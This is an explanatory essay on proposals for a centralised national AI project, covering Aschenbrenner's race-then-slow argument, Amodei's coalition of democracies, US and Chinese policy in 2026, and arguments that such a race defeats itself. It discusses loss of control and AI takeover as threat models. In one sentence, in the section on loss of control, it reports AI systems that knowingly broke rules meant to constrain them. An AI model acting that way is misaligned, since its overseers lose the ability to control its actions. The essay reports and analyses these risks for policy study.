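# Whether a centralised national AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether it could recognise that its own strategy is too dangerous

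## What a centralised national AI project is and what the two questions ask

A centralised national AI project is a single programme, led or controlled by a national government, that concentrates the country's frontier AI development. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Such a project is usually called a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. None exists as of December 2026. Most proposals concern the United States, with China as the rival, and most aim at AI well beyond human ability.

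Whether a project of this kind makes sense depends heavily on two questions. Barnett and Scher (2025) include both in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda they wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI. The first is what a decisive strategic advantage over other countries would look like and how a project might get it. The second is "How could the US National Project recognize that its strategy is too dangerous?"

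That second wording assumes that the strategy is too dangerous, as Barnett and Scher openly believe. They expect a national project to miss its own goals and to run a high risk of catastrophe, and they would prefer an international stop to frontier development. They discuss the project because they think the US government is likely to attempt it. Someone who doesn't share their view can ask more neutrally whether being first would give one state a superiority that no rival could resist, and whether the project could tell a safe path from an unsafe one and stop if it was on the unsafe one.

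### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. The move from AGI to superintelligence could be quick if AI systems do the research that improves AI, since each improvement would then speed up the next. This rapid acceleration is called an intelligence explosion. Barnett and Scher distinguish an explosion driven by software alone, on existing chips, from ones that also need better chip designs or more chip production. They think a national project might try to set off an explosion on purpose by running its own models as researchers.

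The project's end product would be a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the file has the model.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. If alignment fails in a capable enough system, the result may be loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. To show that a system won't do this, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer who cannot write a convincing safety case might call a halt, which means stopping the development of more capable AI. One project can halt alone, though its rival may then overtake it, or several states can halt under an agreement.

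### A lead, a military edge and a decisive advantage

People arguing about national projects often assume that being ahead in AI means being able to dictate to everyone else, but a project can be ahead and still be far from having that power.

A lead is how far one developer is ahead of the next, in calendar time or in capability. A six-month lead is a modest gap in capability while models improve slowly, but it might be an enormous one during an intelligence explosion.

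A lead in AI could give a country a large military edge through better cyberattacks, better intelligence or faster weapons design, though it would still have to build the weapons and train its forces to use them. Even a very large edge leaves the weaker side able to do harm. The United States is far stronger than North Korea but has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Between great powers, the main obstacle to a decisive advantage is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack.

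The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Barnett and Scher define it in nearly the same way. In practice, a state with this advantage could impose its will on all its rivals, and none could effectively resist or retaliate. A state that could overwhelm China's armed forces would still lack a decisive strategic advantage if trying to dictate to Moscow would lose it three cities to Russian submarines.

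Barnett and Scher list seven ways a US project could fail, roughly in the order they would arise. The first five are too small a lead, the spread of dangerous capabilities to terrorists or rogue states, war, technical limits and misaligned AI. The sixth is failure to gain a decisive advantage, and the seventh is failure of government, such as an authoritarian seizure of power. So a project could stay ahead, build superintelligence and align it, yet still have no way to prevent a nuclear second strike. Rivals might also sabotage the project before it could turn its AI into a decisive advantage.

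Barnett and Scher also mention advantages other than weapons, including mass persuasion, strong defensive technology, and AI workers who make one country so much richer that it can turn wealth into stable control. They want a project to decide in advance which capability it needs, so that it can stop at AI good enough to deliver it. A project that plans to build superintelligence first and work out the use later takes on more risk of misalignment. This connects the two questions, because the less capable the AI a project needs, the less danger it has to detect.

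Detection is also only part of recognising danger, because a project could have excellent warning signs and nobody in a position to act on them. Barnett and Scher ask which tests, forecasts and monitoring of deployed models could warn the project's leaders, and how those leaders would find out whether alignment is hard. They then ask who would have the authority to change course, and what would motivate people to do so when they might lose power as a result.

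### Forms a project could take

Outright nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of AI companies, gets the most attention, but Barnett and Scher describe other forms. The government could found its own project, enter a public-private partnership, or back one developer and let it absorb or outpace the rest. They also think a project might begin as a partnership meant to preserve the American lead and become more centralised once the government wants a decisive advantage.

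The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) treats formal seizure as the far end of a continuum. The important questions along that continuum are who holds the models, who may use them, who decides on their release and who has the final say. The essay predicts that the US government will first gain visibility through mandatory reporting and model tests. It will then require permission for some activities, such as access to large training runs or the release of weights. Next, it will draw the companies into its own operations through classified development, military contracts and priority access to chips and power. The essay expects hard nationalisation to become a serious option only if these measures fall short, or after a crisis.

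Most of that path would not amount to a national project, which needs both control and concentration. A government can have a good deal of one with little of the other. For example, a government that strictly licenses five competing companies has control, but the work is still split among them. If a favoured company absorbs its competitors and its board still makes the final decisions, the work is concentrated but the government doesn't have much control.

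Barnett and Scher use the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as reference points for scale. Each cost about half a percent of American GDP in its peak years, which would be about $150 billion a year in an economy of roughly $30 trillion.

The Manhattan Project is a weaker guide to anything other than money, because it did not have to take over a large commercial industry. Today's AI companies have contracts with cloud providers, chip suppliers, power companies and business customers. The Cairo Review's essay points out that a takeover would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that no one could settle quickly. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy in the wrong direction.

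### The United States in December 2026

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made the clearest official call for a national AI project. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on relations with China. MeriTalk reported that the top recommendation of 32 was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report also called on the Secretary of Defense to give AI-related items the top priority rating for defence orders, to give the project national priority. The commission's definition of AGI is unusually demanding and closer to what most people call superintelligence. It requires systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task.

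The commissioners also seem to have had in mind something less centralised than the name suggested. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the programme would work through contracts with AI companies and that the executive branch would fill in the details. Congress has not created the programme. The commission's next *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a new agency for export controls and sanctions.

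The government came closest to compulsion in February 2026, in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that on 24 February officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act if it did not give way by that Friday.

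The Defense Production Act is a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Barnett and Scher name its Title I as one possible legal route for bringing American AI companies into a national project, so the extent of the power matters beyond the government's dispute with Anthropic. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers within Title I. The government can require that its orders be filled first, which it does regularly and nobody in the dispute contested. It can also require companies to accept contracts, and it can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions the president chooses. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and courts have hardly tested it.

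Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of that language slightly favours the government if it only wants an existing model without contractual limits. An order to retrain the model looks much more like a demand for a new product, which the statute does not clearly cover, and it might also violate the company's freedom of speech. On this reading, a national project could use the Act to get quick access to models that companies already sell, but the Act would be a weak legal basis for ordering them to build superintelligence.

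No court had to decide, because the government chose to exclude Anthropic instead. Anthropic's chief executive refused the demand two days after the meeting. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that in August a federal court in California set aside a designation under one statute, and that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under another by two votes to one. A government trying to gather the country's best developers into one programme would be unlikely to shut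 one of them out of defence work. Yet The Cairo Review's essay also cites reports from June that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

So far, the government has more often requested access to new models before their release than demanded it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to submit advanced models for government review for 30 days before release and rejects licensing. But that same month, officials had Anthropic suspend access to a model called Fable 5. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, which The Cairo Review's essay interprets as contingency planning.

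Nationalisation became a mainstream topic that summer, mostly for reasons that had little to do with strategic advantage. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, describes an odd convergence between Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump. Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, so that a public fund would hold votes and board seats and pay dividends to citizens. Days later Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, objected that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of corporate and state power. From the left, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called for full nationalisation, arguing that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction.

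The stakes under serious discussion are much smaller than the one Sanders wants. According to reports in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts stakes, subsidies and dependence on government contracts as nationalisation, and concludes that it has already begun. That definition is too wide for the questions here. A passive 5% holding, the kind Kalash recommends, would give the government a claim on profits but would not let it decide what a company trains or when it stops.

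Some stakes do give the government power, such as the "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto certain company decisions. In early December, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reported that Trump had also raised the idea of a stake in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on. He has not announced a decision.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals on frontier AI before Congress, none of which is law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. The proposals would leave several private developers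 competing, but a government that later wanted a centralised project would already have some of the institutions and powers it needed. Democrats take control of Congress in 2027, and *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that they want action on AI.

### China in December 2026

China's government has far more leverage over its companies, so it has less need to seize them. The Cairo Review's essay calls China's approach "state steering". Officials use registration rules, state purchasing, the allocation of computing power and partnerships with state-owned firms to shape what private developers do, while the developers still compete for engineers and customers. An outright takeover could drive away the talent that makes the developers useful.

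These developers also publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download, rather than guarding them as national assets. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that this is a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI.

Sources disagree about how close the developers are to China's armed forces. The Cairo Review's essay finds no evidence of deep involvement, but the House committee devotes an annex to the developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. The essay suggests that Beijing could impose harder control if, for example, evidence emerged that American companies had crossed a dangerous capability threshold while China still relied on private firms with their own aims. Even then, it predicts that Beijing would tighten licensing and give firms direct instructions well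 before any formal seizure.

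## The case for racing ahead and then slowing down

The best-known argument for a national project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He argues that the United States must reach superintelligence before China, and that a large enough lead would let it slow down when the technology becomes most dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants democracies to lead and to use some of their lead to proceed more cautiously, but he would leave the work with private companies.

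Both men have money at stake. Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, and Amodei runs a company that competes with Chinese developers. Their financial interests are a good reason to examine their premises closely, but don't make any of those premises false.

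### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner does not number his premises, but his argument comes down to five.

1. AI will automate AI research. An AI researcher reads papers, thinks of an experiment, runs it and interprets the result, all on a computer. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner suggests that AI could match the best humans at this by the end of 2027. He estimates that the chips available by then could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, who would soon work at ten or more times human speed.

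2. An intelligence explosion will follow. Better algorithms had been making AI about three times more efficient each year. Aschenbrenner thinks automated researchers could fit ten years of such gains, a factor of 100,000, into a year or less. He compares this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, except that it would start from systems already as good as expert researchers.

3. Superintelligence will compress decades of military research into years. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what such a gap means. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power.

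4. An authoritarian rival would do the same. Aschenbrenner expects China to make an all-out effort once its leaders see what AGI means. He thinks it could produce adequate chips, build power stations faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacks. A dictator with superintelligence could then dominate other countries and use obedient robot soldiers and police to end the risk of revolt at home.

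5. Only a government can secure the work. Aschenbrenner doubts that any company could keep its model weights from a state that made stealing them a top priority. In *The Project*, he lists what real security would take, including extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and physical protection for data centres. He also thinks it would be absurd to let a chief executive command the most powerful weapon in the world.

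He concludes that some form of government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. He offers this mainly as a prediction, though he also calls the project the only sane option.

The intelligence explosion is the boldest step in the argument, and Aschenbrenner discusses several obstacles to it. The most important is limited computing power, because researchers have to run experiments to test their ideas, and 100 million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. He therefore assumes that a million times more research effort would make progress only ten times faster. He thinks automated researchers could get more out of each chip because they would make fewer mistakes, test more ideas at small scale and predict more results in advance. Colleagues at AI companies agreed with him that avoiding bugs and uninformative experiments could cut the computing needed for most projects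 by a factor of three to ten.

He concedes that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, which he thinks would delay the explosion by a couple of years. The counterargument he found most compelling came from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning don't contribute more to progress at the leading companies. If extra human researchers add little without more computing power, the same might be true of extra AI researchers.

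Kannegieter (2024) objected early on that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared the forecasts with events up to 21 May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones had come true or were on track. The political forecasts had done less well. The AI companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and democracies had not formed a coalition. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or later, so the political forecasts could still come true.

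### What "The Project" would be

"The Project" is Aschenbrenner's name for the government effort. He allows that the state might seize AI companies and put their staff on the military payroll, but he expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. AI companies and large cloud providers would form a joint venture with the government, and the companies would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for chips and power on an enormous scale. Because the work would be concentrated in one effort under government control, it would be a national project even if the companies kept their shareholders.

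Aschenbrenner wants some checks on the project. Congress did not know about the original Manhattan Project, but he suggests that the Senate should confirm this one's key officials. He also expects private companies to develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period is over, much as Boeing built military bombers before it used the technology in the 707 airliner.

He would have Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries pool their resources with the United States. His model is the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt committed to developing the atomic bomb together and using it only by mutual consent. Other countries, including some non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the allies would not use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety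 rules.

### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner takes seriously the danger of racing towards a technology that might escape human control. In the chapter *Superalignment*, he is optimistic that developers will muddle through, partly because millions of automated researchers could work on alignment. But he warns that AI could go from human level to far beyond it in less than a year, and that managing this transition would require extreme competence.

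Aschenbrenner's answer is for the project to be far enough ahead that it can delay without losing its lead. It might stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure it can trust its systems. It might also move a large share of its chips from building better models to alignment research. A six-month stop would leave a project with a two-year lead about 18 months ahead, but it would put one with a two-month lead four months behind. He thinks a project with such a short lead would almost certainly not stop at all.

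This calculation is right only if the rival continues at its own pace and learns nothing from the leader. If a spy copies the model weights, the leader loses its lead that day, which is why Aschenbrenner considers security necessary for safety.

The need to use a lead to slow down is also his best reason for wanting a single project. Suppose the United States is two years ahead of China, but its top companies are only two months apart. Any company that stopped for six months would fall behind a domestic competitor, so all of them would have to act as if they were in a close race. A single project would have no domestic competitor and could use the full two years.

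Aschenbrenner does not think a treaty could provide the time instead. If a few months' lead in AI can be decisive, a state that secretly breaks an agreement might win everything. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by cheating. He would offer China a deal only once an American victory was clear. China would get a share of the benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs, in exchange for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

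Even if the project had time to slow down, its leaders might not use it well. Aschenbrenner imagines them looking at ambiguous alignment tests and wondering whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights. He admits that he isn't confident a government project would handle such choices competently, but he trusts the companies even less.

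### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei calls his version an "entente strategy". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he described a coalition of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead, which might be temporary, to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Eventually its remaining opponents would be isolated enough to prefer the same bargain to competing with a stronger enemy.

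Racing ahead and then slowing down does not necessarily require a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI Arms Races* notes that people who favour racing rarely use Bostrom's term, and that Amodei's phrase is "robust military superiority". Amodei's plan only requires rivals to conclude that they would do better by accepting the offer.

In 2024 Amodei wanted the lead mainly to protect democracies and limit repression elsewhere. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he gave it a second use. He argues that nobody can stop AI development or slow it very much, since authoritarian states would carry on if democracies stopped. But democracies could hold those states back for a few years by denying them chips, until those states learned to make their own. Democracies could then "spend" this buffer on building AI more carefully.

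Amodei's idea is close to Aschenbrenner's, with two large differences. He would gain much of the time needed by slowing the rival, and he would manage the race between American companies through common laws and industry standards rather than by merging them.

He also worries more about what democracies might do with the technology. Among the actors who might use AI to seize power, he ranks democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies such as his own. Democratic safeguards depend partly on how many people a government needs to cooperate, and a government with powerful AI would need far fewer. He therefore calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. Its general direction is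 consistent, but the 2024 coalition plan did not include the safety buffer.

Amodei had previously favoured laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices and test results. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted binding tests modelled on aircraft certification. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government would be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

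Amodei had also added conditions for his coalition's own members. They would share chips, defend one another and keep full authority over their own affairs, but all would have to reject AI-powered repression. Less democratic countries could join if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would. Amodei still wants to contain and outcompete repressive regimes that stay outside. But he also worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, which is a reason to avoid both a single state project and an unregulated company.

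### Which premises carry the conclusion

Some of Aschenbrenner's premises could be false even if others are true. If AI systems did most AI research but a shortage of computing power kept progress near its current rate, superintelligence might still arrive, but governments would have years to write rules and correct them. Aschenbrenner says that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly, so his preference for a wartime project over strict regulation depends heavily on the intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion on existing chips, which matters for his timetable because chip factories take years to build.

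Even a full intelligence explosion might not transform warfare so quickly, since someone would still have to build the weapons that a superintelligence designed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Aschenbrenner relies on robot factories for production to keep up with invention. If those factories took a long time to build, coming first would be worth much less, and the AI would be no easier to control.

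Aschenbrenner argues for racing because China could be a serious competitor, but his plan for safety works best if China is about two years behind. He reconciles the two mainly through security. He expects Western developers to be comfortably ahead by default because they have better algorithms, but he thinks they will lose this advantage if China can steal their work. Preventing theft is therefore the plan's most important measure. But if China could catch up through its own research or by building far more data centres, even a perfectly secure American project would be in the close race that he considers most dangerous.

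The strategy also assumes, beyond the five premises, that the project's leaders would notice the danger, choose to stop, and solve the problem in the time they had. A project could be two years ahead, pause for six months and learn nothing useful about alignment, so the result could still be loss of control even if all five premises were true.

### Whether a government takeover follows

Someone could accept all the technical premises and still see no need for a government takeover. Every modern army depends on electricity, steel and computers, yet governments did not need a Manhattan Project to get them. They buy these from private industry and keep only the last few steps secret, such as the design of a stealth bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls so much of the process of making them. If AI is more like electricity, the armed forces can combine commercial models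 with their own data and tools, and keep only those additions secret. Officials' behaviour in 2026 is consistent with this so far. They fought Anthropic over the terms of use and asked to review new models, but left development in private hands.

Aschenbrenner's essays contain a reply. Knowing how to generate electricity isn't enough to build a stealth bomber, but someone who copies the weights of an automated AI researcher has the researcher and can use it to start another intelligence explosion. In that case, the general model itself must be kept secret. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company already, which would make the security problem even more urgent.

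This is a good reason for the government to take charge of security, but it doesn't show that there should be only one developer. The government could impose military-grade protection on several competing companies, as it does when rival defence contractors work on secret aircraft. The case for merging them has to rest on the danger of a race between them. Amodei would control that race by law, but Aschenbrenner thinks regulators could not keep up with an intelligence explosion in which the situation changed every week. Amodei partly supports this view when he complains that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses.

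Aschenbrenner also has to explain why so much power would be safer with the government than with a company. He points to courts, elected institutions and generals who refuse illegal orders, which have restrained the American government for centuries. But generals can refuse only while the army needs them. He recognises this about China, where he fears that a robot army would free a dictator from the risk of a coup. It would do the same for an American president. Amodei proposes giving courts and legislators, as well as commanders, oversight of autonomous weapons, possibly by letting judges control an off switch.

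## The case that such a race defeats itself

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to reach superintelligence first because of how powerful it would be. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a technology powerful enough to justify a race would also make the race disastrous for everyone in it, including the winner.

Katzke and Futerman's argument starts from two assumptions that people who favour racing already make. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which here amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. The other is that states understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. They don't defend either assumption, because they only want to know what would follow from them. Someone who rejects the first assumption can ignore the argument, but then has little reason to race.

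They think three dangers follow: war between great powers, loss of control, and the end of liberal democracy in the winning country. A project would meet these dangers roughly in that order and would have to survive them all. If it had, say, a 70% chance of getting past each one, its chance of getting past all three would be about one in three.

### War before the finish

A nuclear-armed state that expected an American project to neutralise its deterrent would have a motive to sabotage or attack the project first. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a project might avoid sabotage or attack. The rival might not have recognised the significance of superintelligence, but then there is nobody to race against. The project might stay secret, but its data centres, its power use and the movements of its researchers would probably reveal it. Or the rival might hold back because it expects to win,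 but then the race is close and neither side has time to spare for safety.

That last possibility complicates Aschenbrenner's plan, which works best with a lead of about two years. A lead that long would alarm a rival, but one short enough to avoid this would leave too little time for safety work. Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If spies can steal the project's work, its lead disappears, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to use force.

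Katzke and Futerman dismiss the possibility of an inattentive rival too quickly. A state might race because it expects its rival to recognise the importance of AI only later, as Aschenbrenner expects of China. If the project got most of the way to its goal while Beijing still regarded AI as an ordinary industry, it might avoid an attack. The state would be gambling on how long Chinese leaders stayed inattentive, and announcing a Manhattan Project would probably alert them.

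A motive for war also doesn't make war likely. Attacking a nuclear power threatens the attacker's own survival, so a rational rival would have to believe that it could do enough damage and still contain the conflict. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might believe this about a limited strike or a cyberattack, but their two assumptions don't establish whether it would.

### Loss of control

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumption of a decisive advantage makes losing control of superintelligence both worse and more likely. They take no position on how hard superintelligence would be to control.

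It would be worse almost by definition, because an AI system that could defeat any great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it. This argument is weaker if the advantage comes from something the AI designs, not from the AI itself. A project that used AI to design a missile defence and then stopped, as Barnett and Scher suggest a project might, would need a less capable and less dangerous system. But that would be an alternative to racing for superintelligence, so it doesn't justify the race.

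The claim about likelihood depends on how fast AI improves. If it improved gradually, rivals could build their own systems before one project gained a decisive advantage, so such an advantage probably requires very rapid progress. Rapid progress leaves little time to develop methods of control, and a method that works on one generation of AI may fail on a much more capable one. Competition also diverts people and chips from safety research.

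Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain this in *Against racing to AGI*, using a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Safety research raises the level of capability that a developer can handle safely. Other AI research raises the level the developer has reached, and evaluations track both. If the developer's capability is about to exceed the safe level, the developer has to be able to hold back. A racing project would find this very hard, so its evaluations would lose much of their value, because it might build its next model even after learning that the model was unsafe.

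Racing also shortens the time available at each stage of AI development. If it doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models and use it for safety work before the next one replaces it. The project will therefore have done less safety research when it reaches a given level of capability than a slower project would have.

Aschenbrenner's answer is that he expects millions of automated researchers to work on alignment. If software does most of the research, calendar time is a poor measure of how much gets done. But the project would still have to decide how many of those researchers to assign to safety, and in a close race each one would slow it down a little. Automated researchers also can't do much to hurry a legislature, or to persuade China not to start a war if it is losing the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think reducing several of the largest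 risks depends on slow political and social work of this kind.

They question whether the winner's lead would be large enough to be decisive, but their point about the intelligence explosion holds even if the lead would be that large. An explosion is the most plausible source of a huge lead, and it is also when people are most likely to lose control of the AI. A government that can't control its AI has no decisive strategic advantage, however capable the AI is. A government is therefore less likely to gain the advantage than to build superintelligence first, possibly much less likely.

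In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply to Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead would give the United States time to get safety right. They argue that a lead helps only if the government wants to use it for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They also cite reports from the summer of 2026 about AI systems that knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them. Those systems were far from superintelligent, but a national project would rely on their successors to do its research.

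Rivals do share one interest in in preventing loss of control, because no state benefits if another's superintelligence escapes. Rendall and colleagues therefore want states to share what they learn about alignment, even without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because these links don't make a warhead more useful, but a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably would also make a rival's AI better at research or weapons design. A racing project might therefore want to keep such a method secret.

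### Power at home

Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China or Russia, but they doubt that the United States would stay democratic after winning. The clearest statement of this argument is *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a short adaptation of their paper. If a system could overpower every foreign army, the few people who controlled it could also overpower the army and police at home. Congress could still pass laws and judges could still rule against the project, but neither could force it to obey.

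Power over foreign countries doesn't automatically give a government power over its own. A president with thousands of nuclear warheads can destroy any country but can't use them to collect taxes at home. Governing takes soldiers, police officers, clerks and technicians, who can refuse orders, and Amodei fears that AI would weaken this safeguard. A project that won the race would give a few officials an AI workforce that could do all these jobs and couldn't refuse orders unless its makers had chosen to let it.

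Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence should refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should. But somebody would have to decide which orders are illegal, and whoever controlled the system's training could remove the refusal. Private suppliers currently provide another, rather crude check because they can object, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. If a national project had absorbed every frontier developer, no independent supplier would be left to do so.

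Good alignment could even increase this danger. An AI system that does exactly what its operators want is less likely to escape human control but more useful to an operator planning a coup. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the two risks may move in opposite directions, so evidence that an AI takeover is unlikely could also be evidence of a greater risk of misuse.

This argument is stronger against a single project than against speed. A race among five American companies would spread power more widely, although it would bring back the domestic competition that Aschenbrenner wants to end. An unhurried international monopoly could concentrate power just as much as an American crash programme. Racing adds secrecy and haste, which leave legislators and the public less time to build effective controls.

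Even if the argument is right, winning could still be better than losing. Someone who thought American democracy had a 70% chance of surviving a US victory might prefer that to certain domination by the Chinese Communist Party. But victory would be worth less than advocates of racing suppose, which affects whether states would want to race.

### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think states face a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to show restraint too. Someone who accepts the dangers of a race might still think it is unavoidable if they see it as a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

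A small example illustrates the difference. Each number is how much one state values an outcome, and the other state has the same preferences.

| This state's choice | The other state restrains itself | The other state races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other state restrains itself. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is above two thirds. If each state is only 60% confident that the other will restrain itself, both will race and get 2, although each would have got 4 if both had shown restraint.

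Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. The average value of racing becomes 2 + 3*p*, which is greater than 4*p* at every probability. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, which trust can't solve because even a state certain of its rival's restraint would race to get 5 instead of 4.

The dispute therefore depends on whether a state would prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. Showing that a mutual race would be terrible isn't enough. If the value of a mutual race falls from 2 to 1, the confidence a state needs that its rival will hold back drops from two thirds to one half in the trust dilemma, but in the prisoner's dilemma racing is still better whatever the rival does. Katzke and Futerman's argument also needs racing alone to be worse than mutual restraint. War and the concentration of power would threaten a lone racer. Loss of control would threaten it less, since a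 project without a competitor could take its time, as Aschenbrenner wants it to.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs show how much depends on this. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. They first lower the value of a mutual race because of its dangers, but racing remains the better choice. They then lower racing alone to 3, since the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. A state that is certain of its rival's restraint is now indifferent, but one with any doubt still does better by racing. They get a trust dilemma only when they also raise mutual restraint to 5, to reflect the benefits of cooperation. They warn that the exact numbers matter little beyond their order, but to get that order they partly discount the decisive advantage that Katzke and Futerman grant.

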